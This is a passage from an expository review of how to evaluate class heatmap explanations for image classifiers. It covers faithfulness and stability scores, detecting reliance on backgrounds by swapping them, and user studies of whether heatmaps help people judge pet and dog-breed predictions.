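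Tomsett and colleagues plausibly suggest that the edge detector succeeds because it gives low values to large areas of even colour, and painting over part of such an area removes little that the classifier needs. The edge detector therefore does well without using any information about the classifier.

Tomsett and colleagues also found that the rankings varied from image to image. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if it is random. Values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable. The highest value they found was 0.48, which fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. A method that scores best on average may therefore do worse than others on a particular image. They stress that they studied one network and one dataset, so their results show that such scores can be unreliable but not that they always are.

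In later comparisons, too, the best method depends on the score used. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) proposes a method that traces evidence back through the layers to the pixels, and compares it with several class heatmap methods on photographs of pets and birds. On the pets, the new method had the best deletion score, 0.384 against 0.571 for the next best (lower is better). On the birds, Score-CAM's deletion score was 0.426, about 2.6 times the new method's. But Score-CAM's maps overlapped best with the animals on both datasets.

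Even closely related scores can disagree. *Benchmarking Class Activation Map Methods for Explainable Brain Hemorrhage Classification* (Rafati, Hoseyni and colleagues, 2025) compared nine methods on brain scans. HiResCAM best matched the boxes around the bleeding, and Ablation-CAM best matched the bleeding's exact outline. In the breast-scan study, Grad-CAM had the best deletion score overall, but an attention-based method did better when only the brightest regions counted. The two methods had similar scores even though their maps for scans without a lesion looked noticeably different.

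A comparison of heatmap methods on a pet classifier is more useful if it reports results for at least two ways of filling in removed pixels and shows how much the scores vary between photographs. It is also more useful if it includes scores for two baselines that don't use the network, an edge detector and a ranking of pixels by closeness to the centre. If a heatmap method can't beat those baselines, even a good average score is weak evidence that its heatmaps depend on the trained network.

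### Small changes to the photograph

The last test measures how stable the heatmap is. The user makes a change to the image that is too small to matter to a person, such as slightly different brightness, faint noise or a shift of a few pixels, and computes the heatmap again. Average Sensitivity, one of the scores that Møller and colleagues report, summarises how much the heatmap differs across many such changes.

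Méloux and colleagues cite studies in which minor changes to the input radically altered an attribution map, and others in which researchers constructed inputs to change the map almost at will while keeping the network's output the same. Such constructed inputs are unlikely to occur by accident in ordinary photographs, but they show that the output alone doesn't determine the map.

On a coarse grid, a small shift of the image can move the heatmap's brightest point by a whole cell. A four-pixel shift can do this if each cell is 32 pixels wide and two neighbouring cells over a dog's head have nearly equal values. A fair comparison of the two maps requires shifting the second one back by four pixels and treating a move of one cell as no change.

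High stability is weak evidence of faithfulness. A heatmap that always shows the same blob in the middle of the picture is perfectly stable, and an edge detector is fairly stable too. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared Grad-CAM maps from two kinds of convolutional network with attention maps from a small vision transformer. The maps from one of the convolutional networks, a DenseNet, were very stable but did poorly on the deletion test. The paper suggests that they may be "*consistently* unfaithful", highlighting the same irrelevant region every time.

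Testers also need to record the class score, because a map can change for good reason. If faint noise lowers the dog score from 3 to −1, a faithful map should change, and the problem is in the classifier. If the score stays at 3 but the bright area moves from the dog's face to the sofa, the problem is more likely in the heatmap, though the network may have switched between two equally good sources of evidence. Conversely, when faint noise made VGG-16 label the boxer photograph "airliner", the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" stayed on the dog although the probability of that class had collapsed.

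## Looking for reliance on the background

Heatmaps are perhaps best known for exposing classifiers that rely on the background. If most dogs in the training photographs are on grass and most cats are on sofas, a network can do well by recognising grass. Grass is a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful link to it. Relying on such a signal is also called shortcut learning or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues.

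Test accuracy often fails to reveal reliance on the background. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that the test photographs tend to have the same flaw as the training photographs, so the shortcut works on them too. A map that highlights the lawn would reveal the fault, but the evidence that people find such faults by looking at maps is weaker than the famous examples suggest.

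### A husky in the snow

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the most famous example, a classifier deliberately trained to be bad. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a weighted sum of activations from the first max-pooling layer of an ImageNet network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

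The explanations came from LIME, a method introduced in the same paper, and were not class heatmaps. LIME divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches, and runs the classifier on each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The picture shows only the patches that count most towards the class.

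The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of which were correct. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow, labelled "husky", and a husky on snow, labelled "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. Then they saw the same photographs with explanations and answered the same questions again.

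| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped, but the fault was unusually easy to find. Snow is bright, it fills much of the picture, and both mistakes were clues to it. Twelve students had mentioned it before they saw any explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small. The study also had no group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Nobody rated a good classifier, so the study can't show whether the explanations would have lowered trust in a good one too.

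LIME explains a label by the presence or absence of patches of the image, so it can't show every kind of fault. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Patches can't explain that label, because the whole picture is sepia.

### Dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) built a similar fault into a larger classifier and tested 15 methods on it. They cut dogs and birds out of photographs, then pasted every dog onto a bamboo forest and every bird onto a sky. They trained a convolutional network on these composite images, then gave it pictures of bamboo and sky without any animals. The network gave the label that had gone with the background in training 97% of the time.

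The 15 methods included LIME, and most of them produce pixel attribution maps. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM, the similarity measure from the randomisation tests, to compare each method's map with two versions of the correct map. Both versions leave the animal blank. The first marks the whole background evenly, and the second weights it by the method's own map for the same scene without an animal. On the first version, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. On the second, the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, while random noise scored almost zero. The highest score, 0.98, came from one of the two methods that scored below 0.1 on the first version.

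The maps did mark the background, though how well depends on the definition of a correct map. But they may not have marked it because the network relied on it. Guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly change when the network's weights are random, scored 0.82 on the second version, about the same as the plain gradient's 0.83. A bamboo forest is full of edges, and a method that picks up edges would highlight it for any network. Ruling this out requires maps of the same pictures from a network that ignores the bamboo.

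The maps did not help find wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training photographs, then compared each mislabelled photograph's map with its map from a network trained with the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, depending on the method. A dog labelled "bird" would have much the same map as one labelled "dog", which isn't surprising, since the dog is in the same place either way.

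The user study used a different classifier, a ResNet-50 trained to distinguish ten breeds of dog. In the training photographs, each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles, a highway for pugs and snow for Great Pyrenees. The 54 participants, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs with predictions and maps, then rated whether they would recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

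The maps came from plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of a photograph) and integrated gradients. With both plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal classifier and 2 for the one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both classifiers.

A drop of two points is substantial, and most participants noticed that the maps highlighted something they didn't expect, but some still recommended the classifier. With integrated gradients, the average rating was a little higher for the faulty classifier than for the normal one (3.05 compared with 2.8). Participants were much firmer in rejecting a classifier trained on random labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, mainly because its predictions were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people can judge dog breeds for themselves, and might depend more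 on the maps in a task they know nothing about.

### When nobody mentions the signal

A researcher who has pasted dogs onto bamboo knows to look at the bamboo, but someone who receives a finished classifier doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this second situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they tied one class to a small text tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background.

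They first checked that the networks relied on these signals. They added the signal to images that lacked it and that the network did not assign to the chosen class, and counted how many it then assigned to that class. If the class is "pug", and the network labels 90 of 100 photographs of other breeds "pug" after they add a tag, its "spurious score" is 0.90. They counted networks scoring above 0.85 as relying on the signal, and networks scoring below 0.1 for every signal and class as normal.

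This is better evidence of reliance than the result on empty bamboo forests, because the dog stays in the picture and only the signal changes. A two-class network must assign even an empty forest to one of its classes, and the bamboo might still have no effect on its output whenever a dog is in the picture.

Adebayo and colleagues then used SSIM to compare maps in three ways:

- **Known signal:** for images with the signal, they compared the relying network's map with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
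- **Cause for concern:** for images without the signal, they compared the relying network's map with a normal network's map. A high value is bad, because the faulty network's map looks normal.
- **False alarm:** for images with the signal, they made the same comparison between the two networks. A high value is bad, because the normal network's map looks like the faulty one's.

They also compared the normal network's map with the ideal map for the signal. These are the results for dog breeds:

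| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Tag, normal network against the ideal map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
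| Blur, false alarm | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

As a rough guide, Adebayo and colleagues call similarity values of 0.2 to 0.4 weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. By this standard, the maps showed the tag when it was in the photograph, but mostly did not show the blur even when it was there.

The most worrying result is in the fourth row, where networks that did not rely on the tag produced maps that matched the ideal map for the tag almost as well as those from networks that did. With plain gradients, their maps matched slightly better, at 0.76 compared with 0.71. The tag's sharp edges may be one reason. SSIM may also exaggerate the match, because the ideal map is almost entirely blank and any mostly dark map resembles it. In either case, a bright tag in one of these maps is poor evidence that the network uses the tag.

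The "cause for concern" values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal the tag when the user is unaware of it, but values around 0.4 mean that the two networks' maps did differ noticeably. The comparison lacks a baseline for how much the maps of two normal networks would differ from each other. A simpler reason to agree with the conclusion is that a user usually has only one network, and a map of a photograph without a tag can't highlight the tag.

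The second user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated a dog-breed classifier on the same five-point scale. Adebayo and colleagues randomly chose which participants to warn about possible spurious signals. They also varied what participants saw: predictions alone, SmoothGrad maps, a list of the most influential training images, or TCAV results.

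TCAV tests a concept the user chooses, such as "tag". The user supplies pictures of the concept, and the program finds the direction in a layer's activations that separates them from other pictures. It then measures whether moving the activations in that direction raises the class score.

| Median rating | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
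| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group's median for the faulty classifier fell below 3, the middle of the scale. The SmoothGrad maps lowered the median by a point compared with predictions alone, so they may have raised some doubts. But warning people to look for a signal didn't lower that median further. Only the people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the classifier. However, TCAV can only test a signal that somebody has already thought of.

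Adebayo and colleagues give two rules for using a map to check for a suspected signal. The photograph must contain the signal, and the map must be for the class the signal is tied to. If a tag in the photograph counts towards "pug", for example, a map for "beagle" may leave it out.

### What carries over to class heatmaps

Neither of these studies tested CAM or Grad-CAM. Some of their findings should still apply, because a class heatmap can't highlight something that is missing from the photograph either. If the signal is a blurred background, the heatmap can at best mark the background, and the user still has to guess that the classifier relies on the blur rather than on what the background shows.

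False alarms might be less common with CAM, because a tag is bright only if it activates channels that count towards the class, and sharp edges alone aren't enough. But a coarse cell over a dog's paws also covers some of the grass, so the grass can look bright because of the paws.

A textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), tests Grad-CAM on a network that had learned to identify automobiles by a white square in the corner of the picture. In pictures with the square, the brightest point of the map was inside it 100% of the time for Grad-CAM and 96% for a pixel attribution map. In pictures without the square, the brightest point was still in that corner 92% of the time for Grad-CAM and 56% for the pixel attribution map.

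The textbook presents the 92% as an advantage, because Grad-CAM reveals the shortcut even when the square is absent. This could be a useful hint about the network, but it is a strange explanation of those particular pictures, whose corners contain nothing special. Someone who didn't know about the square might dismiss it as a glitch. The square is also always in the same place, unlike grass or a sofa.

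Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) got a more discouraging result with pets. In *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, they use boxes or outlines during training to make a classifier's Grad-CAM maps concentrate on the object. They trained two networks on a version of the Oxford-IIIT Pet set in which the background was correlated with the species. In the first network, they trained an internal filter to favour the animal's location, and in the second, a close variant of the heatmap itself. The box around the animal contained 35% of the heatmap's total value for the first network and 62% for the second.

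The networks were between 50% and 52% accurate on images of the animals without the backgrounds, about the same as guessing between two species. Swapping the backgrounds changed about 74% of both networks' predictions. The second network's predictions depended mostly on the background, even though its heatmaps were mostly on the animal.

A likely explanation is ResNet-50's huge receptive field, which lets the activations over a cat carry information about the carpet. The result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary networks, because Liang and colleagues had pushed the heatmaps onto the animals, which few owners of a pet classifier would do. It does show that a heatmap on the animal doesn't rule out that the classifier relies on the background.

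Improving the heatmaps also did little for robustness on ordinary bird photographs. Training with an internal filter raised the heatmaps' score for locating the birds from 0.584 to 0.715. With the background heavily blurred or covered in noise, the network trained this way classified 72.0% of the photographs correctly, compared with 71.1% for a normally trained one. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

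*Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) nevertheless calls CAM "a suitable tool" for diagnosing whether a network uses the object or a shortcut. The results on pets support a more limited use, in which a bright background is a good reason to test the classifier but a dark one doesn't justify skipping the test.

### Deciding what to test

The easiest way to get ideas about which background features a classifier might rely on is to look at the training photographs for each label and at the classifier's mistakes. Nearly half of the students in the husky study mentioned the snow after seeing ten photographs, two of which the classifier had mislabeled.

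A language model can suggest more. *SpurLens* (2025) asks GPT-4 to list objects and background elements that commonly appear in pictures of a class, then filters the list with further questions, such as whether an item is part of the object and whether it can exist without it. For "dog", the list might include a lead, grass and a food bowl. SpurLens looks for spurious cues that affect language models that accept images, but such a list is just as useful for a pet classifier. The method drops items that an object detector would struggle to find, such as sunlight, so it would miss a signal like background blur.

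Another approach starts from the network's channels. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced the final layer of ImageNet classifiers with one that uses only 20 to 30 channels per class. A standard ResNet-50, which has 2,048 channels there, dropped from 74.0% to 72.2% accuracy. Online workers looked at photographs from two classes that strongly activated the same channel. They described what the photographs had in common and said whether it was part of the objects or of their surroundings.

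Wong and colleagues then edited some of these patterns into other photographs. Adding a chain-link fence made the classifier predict "ballplayer", and adding water made it predict "snorkel". The edits are much better evidence than the descriptions, which are as uncertain as any other name for a channel. However, the edits reliably changed the predictions only of the network with the new final layer. They changed the original network's predictions only sometimes, so it is important to test the network one intends to use.

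Some methods search through many maps automatically. SpRAy groups pixel attribution maps with similar patterns. If a horse classifier relies on a copyright tag, for example, the maps of photographs with the tag may form their own group. But Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy struggled with complex features and with datasets in which very few images broke the link between a misleading signal and the label. The link is also hardest to notice by other means in those datasets.

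*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, which replaces the inspection of single maps with statistics for a whole dataset. OSCAR compares a classifier's maps with those of a network that predicts a suspected attribute, which for pets might be "indoors". *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) argues that combining maps across a dataset assumes the shortcut is in much the same place in every image, and instead looks for several groups of shortcuts. This seems a better fit for grass, which can be anywhere in a photograph. Both methods start from known attributes, so they are better at locating a suspected shortcut than at discovering an unsuspected one.

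*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) starts from a wrong prediction and looks for the parts of the training images that contributed to it. In one test, some training photographs of dogs had a coloured patch in the corner, and the network then classified ships with the same patch. As the share of dogs with patches increased, the method pointed to the patch more and more. An owner could try this on a real mistake without a theory about its cause. The test was fairly easy, though, because the ships already had the patch.

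*Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes two other methods. RaVL looks for spurious image regions in models that connect images with text, and a method by Kuhn and colleagues finds shortcuts in transformers without needing labels for them. Wherever the idea of a shortcut comes from, someone still has to test whether the classifier in question uses it.

### Swapping the background

If the photographs' backgrounds are labelled, a quick first check is to compare accuracy for dogs on grass, dogs elsewhere, cats on grass and cats elsewhere. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) calls such combinations group labels, and notes that it is hard to identify a network's specific shortcuts without them. But the groups may differ in other ways, such as dogs on sofas tending to be smaller breeds. Putting the *same* dog on both backgrounds avoids this.

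1. Write down a specific hypothesis, such as "grass raises the dog score". A heatmap can suggest it, but has no part in the steps that follow.
2. Choose about 200 dogs and 200 cats that the network didn't see in training, and cut them out. The Oxford-IIIT Pet set has outlines for this.
3. Collect several pictures of lawns and several of sofas, all without animals.
4. Paste each animal onto both kinds of background, in the same position and at the same size, and record the class scores.
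5. As a control, move each animal from one lawn to another, and from one sofa to another.
6. For each animal, subtract the score on a sofa from the score on grass. Report the average difference and how much it varies.

Liang and colleagues took their animals and backgrounds from separate sets of images, so that a background couldn't reveal which animal it had come with. The same precaution is sensible here, because a filled-in hole may still show the animal's outline.

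Here are invented average dog scores for a network with a single output, where a positive score means "dog". Each probability in brackets is calculated from the average score.

| | On grass | On a sofa | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 3.0 (95%) | 1.0 (73%) | 2.0 |
| Cats | −0.5 (38%) | −2.5 (8%) | 2.0 |

Moving an animal from a sofa to grass raises the dog score by 2.0. Replacing a cat with a dog on the same background raises it by 3.5, so this network relies more on the animal than on the grass, but heavily on both. If the differences for the 200 dogs have a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error of their average is about 1.0/√200, or 0.07. If moving a dog from one lawn to another typically changes the score by 0.3, a difference of 2.0 is too large to come from chance or from the pasting.

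All four averages are on the correct side of zero, so someone who recorded only the labels might see few changes and conclude that the background hardly matters. Labels are still worth reporting because they show how often reliance on the background leads to mistakes. In a classifier with many classes, it also helps to record the scores of the main rival classes. Snow might raise the scores for "husky" and "wolf" equally, which wouldn't affect the choice between them.

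Two extra tests help to interpret the result. The first runs the network on the backgrounds alone, as in the bamboo experiment. The second puts the animals on plain grey to show how well the network recognises them without scenery. Neither can replace the swap, because a photograph with no animal or no background is unlike most of the training data.

Pasting can also introduce new signals. A rough outline leaves a rim of the old background around the animal, and a sharp outline may look unnatural. To check whether the edge affects the result, the tester can trim a few pixels from it and repeat the test. Signals such as blur or a colour tint can be tested without pasting. The tester can apply the same blur or tint to photographs of both animals and see whether the dog score changes.

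If the heatmap highlights grass but swapping the background doesn't change the score, the tester should drop the hypothesis that the network relies on grass, at least for the kinds of grass and animals tested. If swapping the background lowers the score by 2.0, the network depends on the background, even if the heatmap covers only the dog.

*RoentMod* (2025), a paper on chest X-rays, notes that both heatmaps and direct tests leave it unclear how to fix a shortcut. In Delzer and Bender's comparison of correction methods, the most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds edited images to the training data to break the link between the signal and the label. The owner could do a simple version of this with the swapped photographs, adding half of the lawns and sofas to the training data and keeping the other half to repeat the test on the retrained classifier.

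## Judging single predictions with the help of a heatmap

Swapping backgrounds tests a classifier on hundreds of photographs, but a user often has to decide whether to believe its label for just one. Many tools display a heatmap to help with that decision. Researchers have tested whether heatmaps help by asking people either to accept or reject a classifier's answer, or to predict its answer for a new photograph.

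### Is this label right?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, ran the experiment closest to a pet owner's situation. Participants saw a photograph, the label a ResNet-34 had given it, and the network's confidence in that label, then answered "yes" or "no" to whether the label was right. One group of 161 people saw photographs from all of ImageNet. Another 159 saw photographs from Stanford Dogs, the part of ImageNet that covers 120 dog breeds.

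Within each group, the researchers gave different people different help:

- nothing beyond the label and the confidence
- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that makes the network most confident
- a map from a salient-object detector, a separate program that marks the most conspicuous object and never uses the classifier
- the three training photographs with the predicted label whose activations were closest to those of the test photograph

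Before each question, everyone also read a short definition of the label and saw three photographs that the network had confidently and correctly placed in that class. Each person answered 30 questions that counted. The network had labelled a third of the photographs in these questions correctly and a third wrongly. The researchers had added faint noise to the remaining third to make the network fail.

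| Help | ImageNet, accuracy | Dogs, accuracy | Dogs, right labels accepted | Dogs, wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% | 79.6% | 67.0% |

The last two columns leave out the photographs with added noise.

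On ImageNet, similar photographs helped significantly more than Grad-CAM, and the three kinds of map did not differ significantly from one another. On dogs, people who saw extremal perturbation maps or similar photographs did significantly worse than people who saw no explanation. Those who saw Grad-CAM maps did slightly worse, but not significantly so. All the dog results are poor, given that two thirds of the labels in the test were wrong and someone who answered "no" every time would have scored about 67%.

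The last two columns show the effect of Grad-CAM. People who saw it accepted slightly more of both the right and the wrong breeds, so they were no better at telling the two apart.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for photographs without added noise in their natural proportions, where the network is right much more often. They compared people with a rule that accepts every label above a fixed confidence. On ImageNet, the rule was right for 80.8% of photographs, people without an explanation for 84.8%, and people with maps for up to 88.8%. The maps did help, but people given maps from the salient-object detector also beat the rule by at least six points. Those maps contain no information about the classifier, so learning what the classifier had used can't explain all of the improvement.

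On dogs, the rule reached 81.1%. People with no explanation or with a map did worse, while those with similar photographs reached 82.9%. This is consistent with the table, although it may not seem so, because the network labels about 71% of the dog photographs correctly and confidently. People with similar photographs accepted 97% of those labels, compared with 87% for people without an explanation. Being ready to agree helps when most labels are right, but it hinders anyone whose job is to catch the mistakes.

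### Where the evidence is, and what it is

Around half of ImageNet consists of man-made things, many of them everyday objects, and people can often see that a label for one of these is wrong without any explanation. Few people know all 120 of ImageNet's dog breeds, so most have to rely more on the network and its heatmap when the label is a breed. But the heatmap for a wrong breed can look as sensible as the heatmap for the right one.

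In this invented example, a photograph shows a Gordon setter, a black dog with tan markings on its chest. Strong sunlight has made the tan fur look pale, so the network labels the dog "Bernese mountain dog", a black and tan breed with a white chest. The table gives the CAM values for both breeds in four cells.

| Class | Head | Chest | Legs | Grass | Class score (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
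| Bernese mountain dog (wrong) | 10 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 5.75 |
| Gordon setter (right) | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 5.50 |

After the program divides each map by its highest value, the chest has a value of 0.9 in one map and 0.8 in the other, and the maps are otherwise identical. Few people would notice this difference in a coloured overlay. Yet the 0.25 gap between the scores makes the wrong breed about 1.3 times as probable as the right one.

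The map for "Bernese mountain dog" correctly shows that the evidence was on the head and chest, where anyone would look to identify either breed. The network's mistake was to treat pale tan fur as white, which a heatmap can't show because it marks only where the evidence is. A contrastive heatmap for the two breeds would at least single out the chest, but the user would still have to know what colour the chest should be.

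How much a sensible-looking map should reassure a user depends on how often wrong answers come with one. Suppose the network is right for 75% of photographs, and 90% of its right answers come with a heatmap centred on the dog. If 85% of its wrong answers do too, seeing such a map raises the probability that the label is right to

0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.85) = 76%

which is hardly more than before. If only 20% of the wrong answers come with a map on the dog, because most mistakes come from the background, the same calculation gives 93%. Heatmaps should therefore help most with classifiers that go wrong by using the wrong part of the picture.

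### Predicting the next answer

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) found this pattern in experiments with 1,150 online participants, about 30 per condition. People studied five photographs along with the classifier's answers, and most of them also saw a map for each photograph. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new photographs without maps, and went through this cycle three times. Because the test had no maps, participants had to apply what they had learned instead of reading the answer off a map.

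There were three tasks. In the first, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by their backgrounds, as in the snow experiment. In the second, participants had to work out how a classifier separated two families of plants by their leaves. The researchers chose families that people couldn't tell apart by the shape of the leaf. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which an ImageNet classifier often confuses. These are the shares of correct predictions, averaged over the three cycles:

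| Help during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map made without the classifier | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

With Grad-CAM, people got much better at predicting the husky classifier's output. Once they had noticed that the classifier used the background, they could apply that rule to any new photograph. On the leaves, plain gradients and SmoothGrad improved predictions significantly, while Grad-CAM's smaller gain was not significant. The maps probably helped because they drew attention to veins or edges, and people could then see how these differed between the families. None of the six methods tested helped with the foxes.

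Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail when the highlighted parts of the two classes look alike. Knowing that a classifier uses the ears is little help without knowing whether pointed or rounded ears count for the class. They compared the highlighted regions using a measure designed to match human judgements of similarity, and found that the more alike the regions looked, the less the maps helped. The explanation is convincing, though the evidence comes from three pairs of classes, and the pairs also differ from one another in other ways.

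An earlier experiment shows that the benefit can be modest with an ordinary classifier. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat in seven photographs and a horse in seven others. For each photograph, participants could consult 12 similar training images marked with the network's successes and mistakes. Half the participants also saw pixel attribution maps for those images.

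The group with maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for the group without, a difference that is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Adding the network's scores for the examples made no significant difference. But the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, four times by mistake, so someone who always predicted a detection would have been right 71% of the time.

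Across all conditions, participants predicted 79.4% of the correct detections, but only 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the misses. The paper's conclusion gives slightly higher figures for false alarms and misses, still below 50%. Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that they didn't fully balance the order of the tasks and included no photographs in which the network correctly found no animal, so the comparison between kinds of result is tentative.

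The maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed the features that mattered to the network, 83.9% of the features named by people with maps were things a map can highlight, such as legs or an outline, compared with 54.6% for people without maps. People without maps more often mentioned colour or the background. If poor contrast was the reason for a miss, the maps may have drawn attention away from it.

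### Choosing between several heatmaps

If one map is hard to judge, seeing maps for several classes might help. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *HIVE*, as part of a set of studies with 950 participants. They showed people a photograph with four Grad-CAM heatmaps, each for a different class, without the class names. The photographs came from ImageNet and from CUB, a collection of 200 bird species. People picked the map they thought belonged to the true class, and also the map they thought belonged to the class the network had chosen. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

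| Participants picked | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true class | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| The network's answer | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

People fell well short of 71.2% when the network was wrong about a bird, finding the true species hardly more often than by guessing. They still identified the network's answer about half the time. The maps therefore gave some clue to the network's prediction, which also pointed people to the true species when the network was right. A user who wants to know the prediction can read it exactly from the class scores.

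Showing people the class names slightly lowered their accuracy on ImageNet. Kim and colleagues suggest that a name may lead people to choose the map that best fits the named object, which is a poor guide to the right answer.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) includes a pilot study with similar tasks, in which 33 people used Grad-CAM and three methods that explain a bird's species by its parts. With Grad-CAM, participants picked the true species from four options 40.4% of the time and the network's answer 38.4% of the time. They did better when they saw a single explanation and had to judge whether the hidden prediction was right. Their balanced accuracy on that task was 64.6%, the highest of the four methods, compared with 50% for guessing.

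The same calculation for a similar task in HIVE gives 52.6% for birds and 57.8% for ImageNet. The newer figure is encouraging, and scattered or oddly placed maps may have helped people notice some of the mistakes. But that figure is based on only three answers per person for each method, and its 95% interval runs from 56% to 73%.

Some user studies test only whether people can tell which object a heatmap is about. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants looked at heatmaps for photographs containing at least two objects, and chose either one of two objects or "none of them". This is a sensible way to test whether a method can separate a dog from a cat in the same photograph, but it doesn't test whether people can tell that the network has named the wrong breed.

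### Do heatmaps raise trust in wrong answers?

In one part of HIVE, people judged one prediction at a time. With Grad-CAM, they thought the network was right in 67.2% of the cases where it had misidentified a bird, and in 55.2% of those where it was wrong about an ImageNet photograph. For correct predictions, the figures were 72.4% and 70.8%. Kim and colleagues call this tendency to believe wrong predictions confirmation bias.

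These results show that people believed many wrong answers while looking at a heatmap, but not that the heatmap caused the belief, because the study had no comparison group without heatmaps. The class names were hidden, so people in such a group would have had nothing to judge.

The dog experiment did have a comparison group. Participants accepted wrong breeds two points more often with Grad-CAM, which could easily be chance, since each figure comes from only about 300 to 350 answers. The nine-point rise with extremal perturbation is less likely to be chance. Showing similar photographs had almost the same effect, so explanations other than heatmaps can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. The photographs probably looked convincing because the wrong breed resembled the right one.

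*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of heatmaps. Of the 47 that compared maps with no explanation, 55.3% found a benefit, 29.8% found harm, and 70.2% found no effect in at least one respect. These percentages overlap because many studies reported more than one kind of result. Several found that maps made people agree with the classifier more often without making them more accurate. In one study, people with maps agreed more with the network's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones. In another, maps led medical experts to see disease in normal images.

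The review also helps explain why the results vary. Maps usually helped people judge the classifier only if its prediction was wrong, and usually helped them classify the picture themselves only if the prediction was right. Maps helped most consistently when people were looking for a hidden bias. They didn't help people understand why a network confused two similar classes, and in one of the studies Müller cites, they made people worse at guessing the network's wrong answers.

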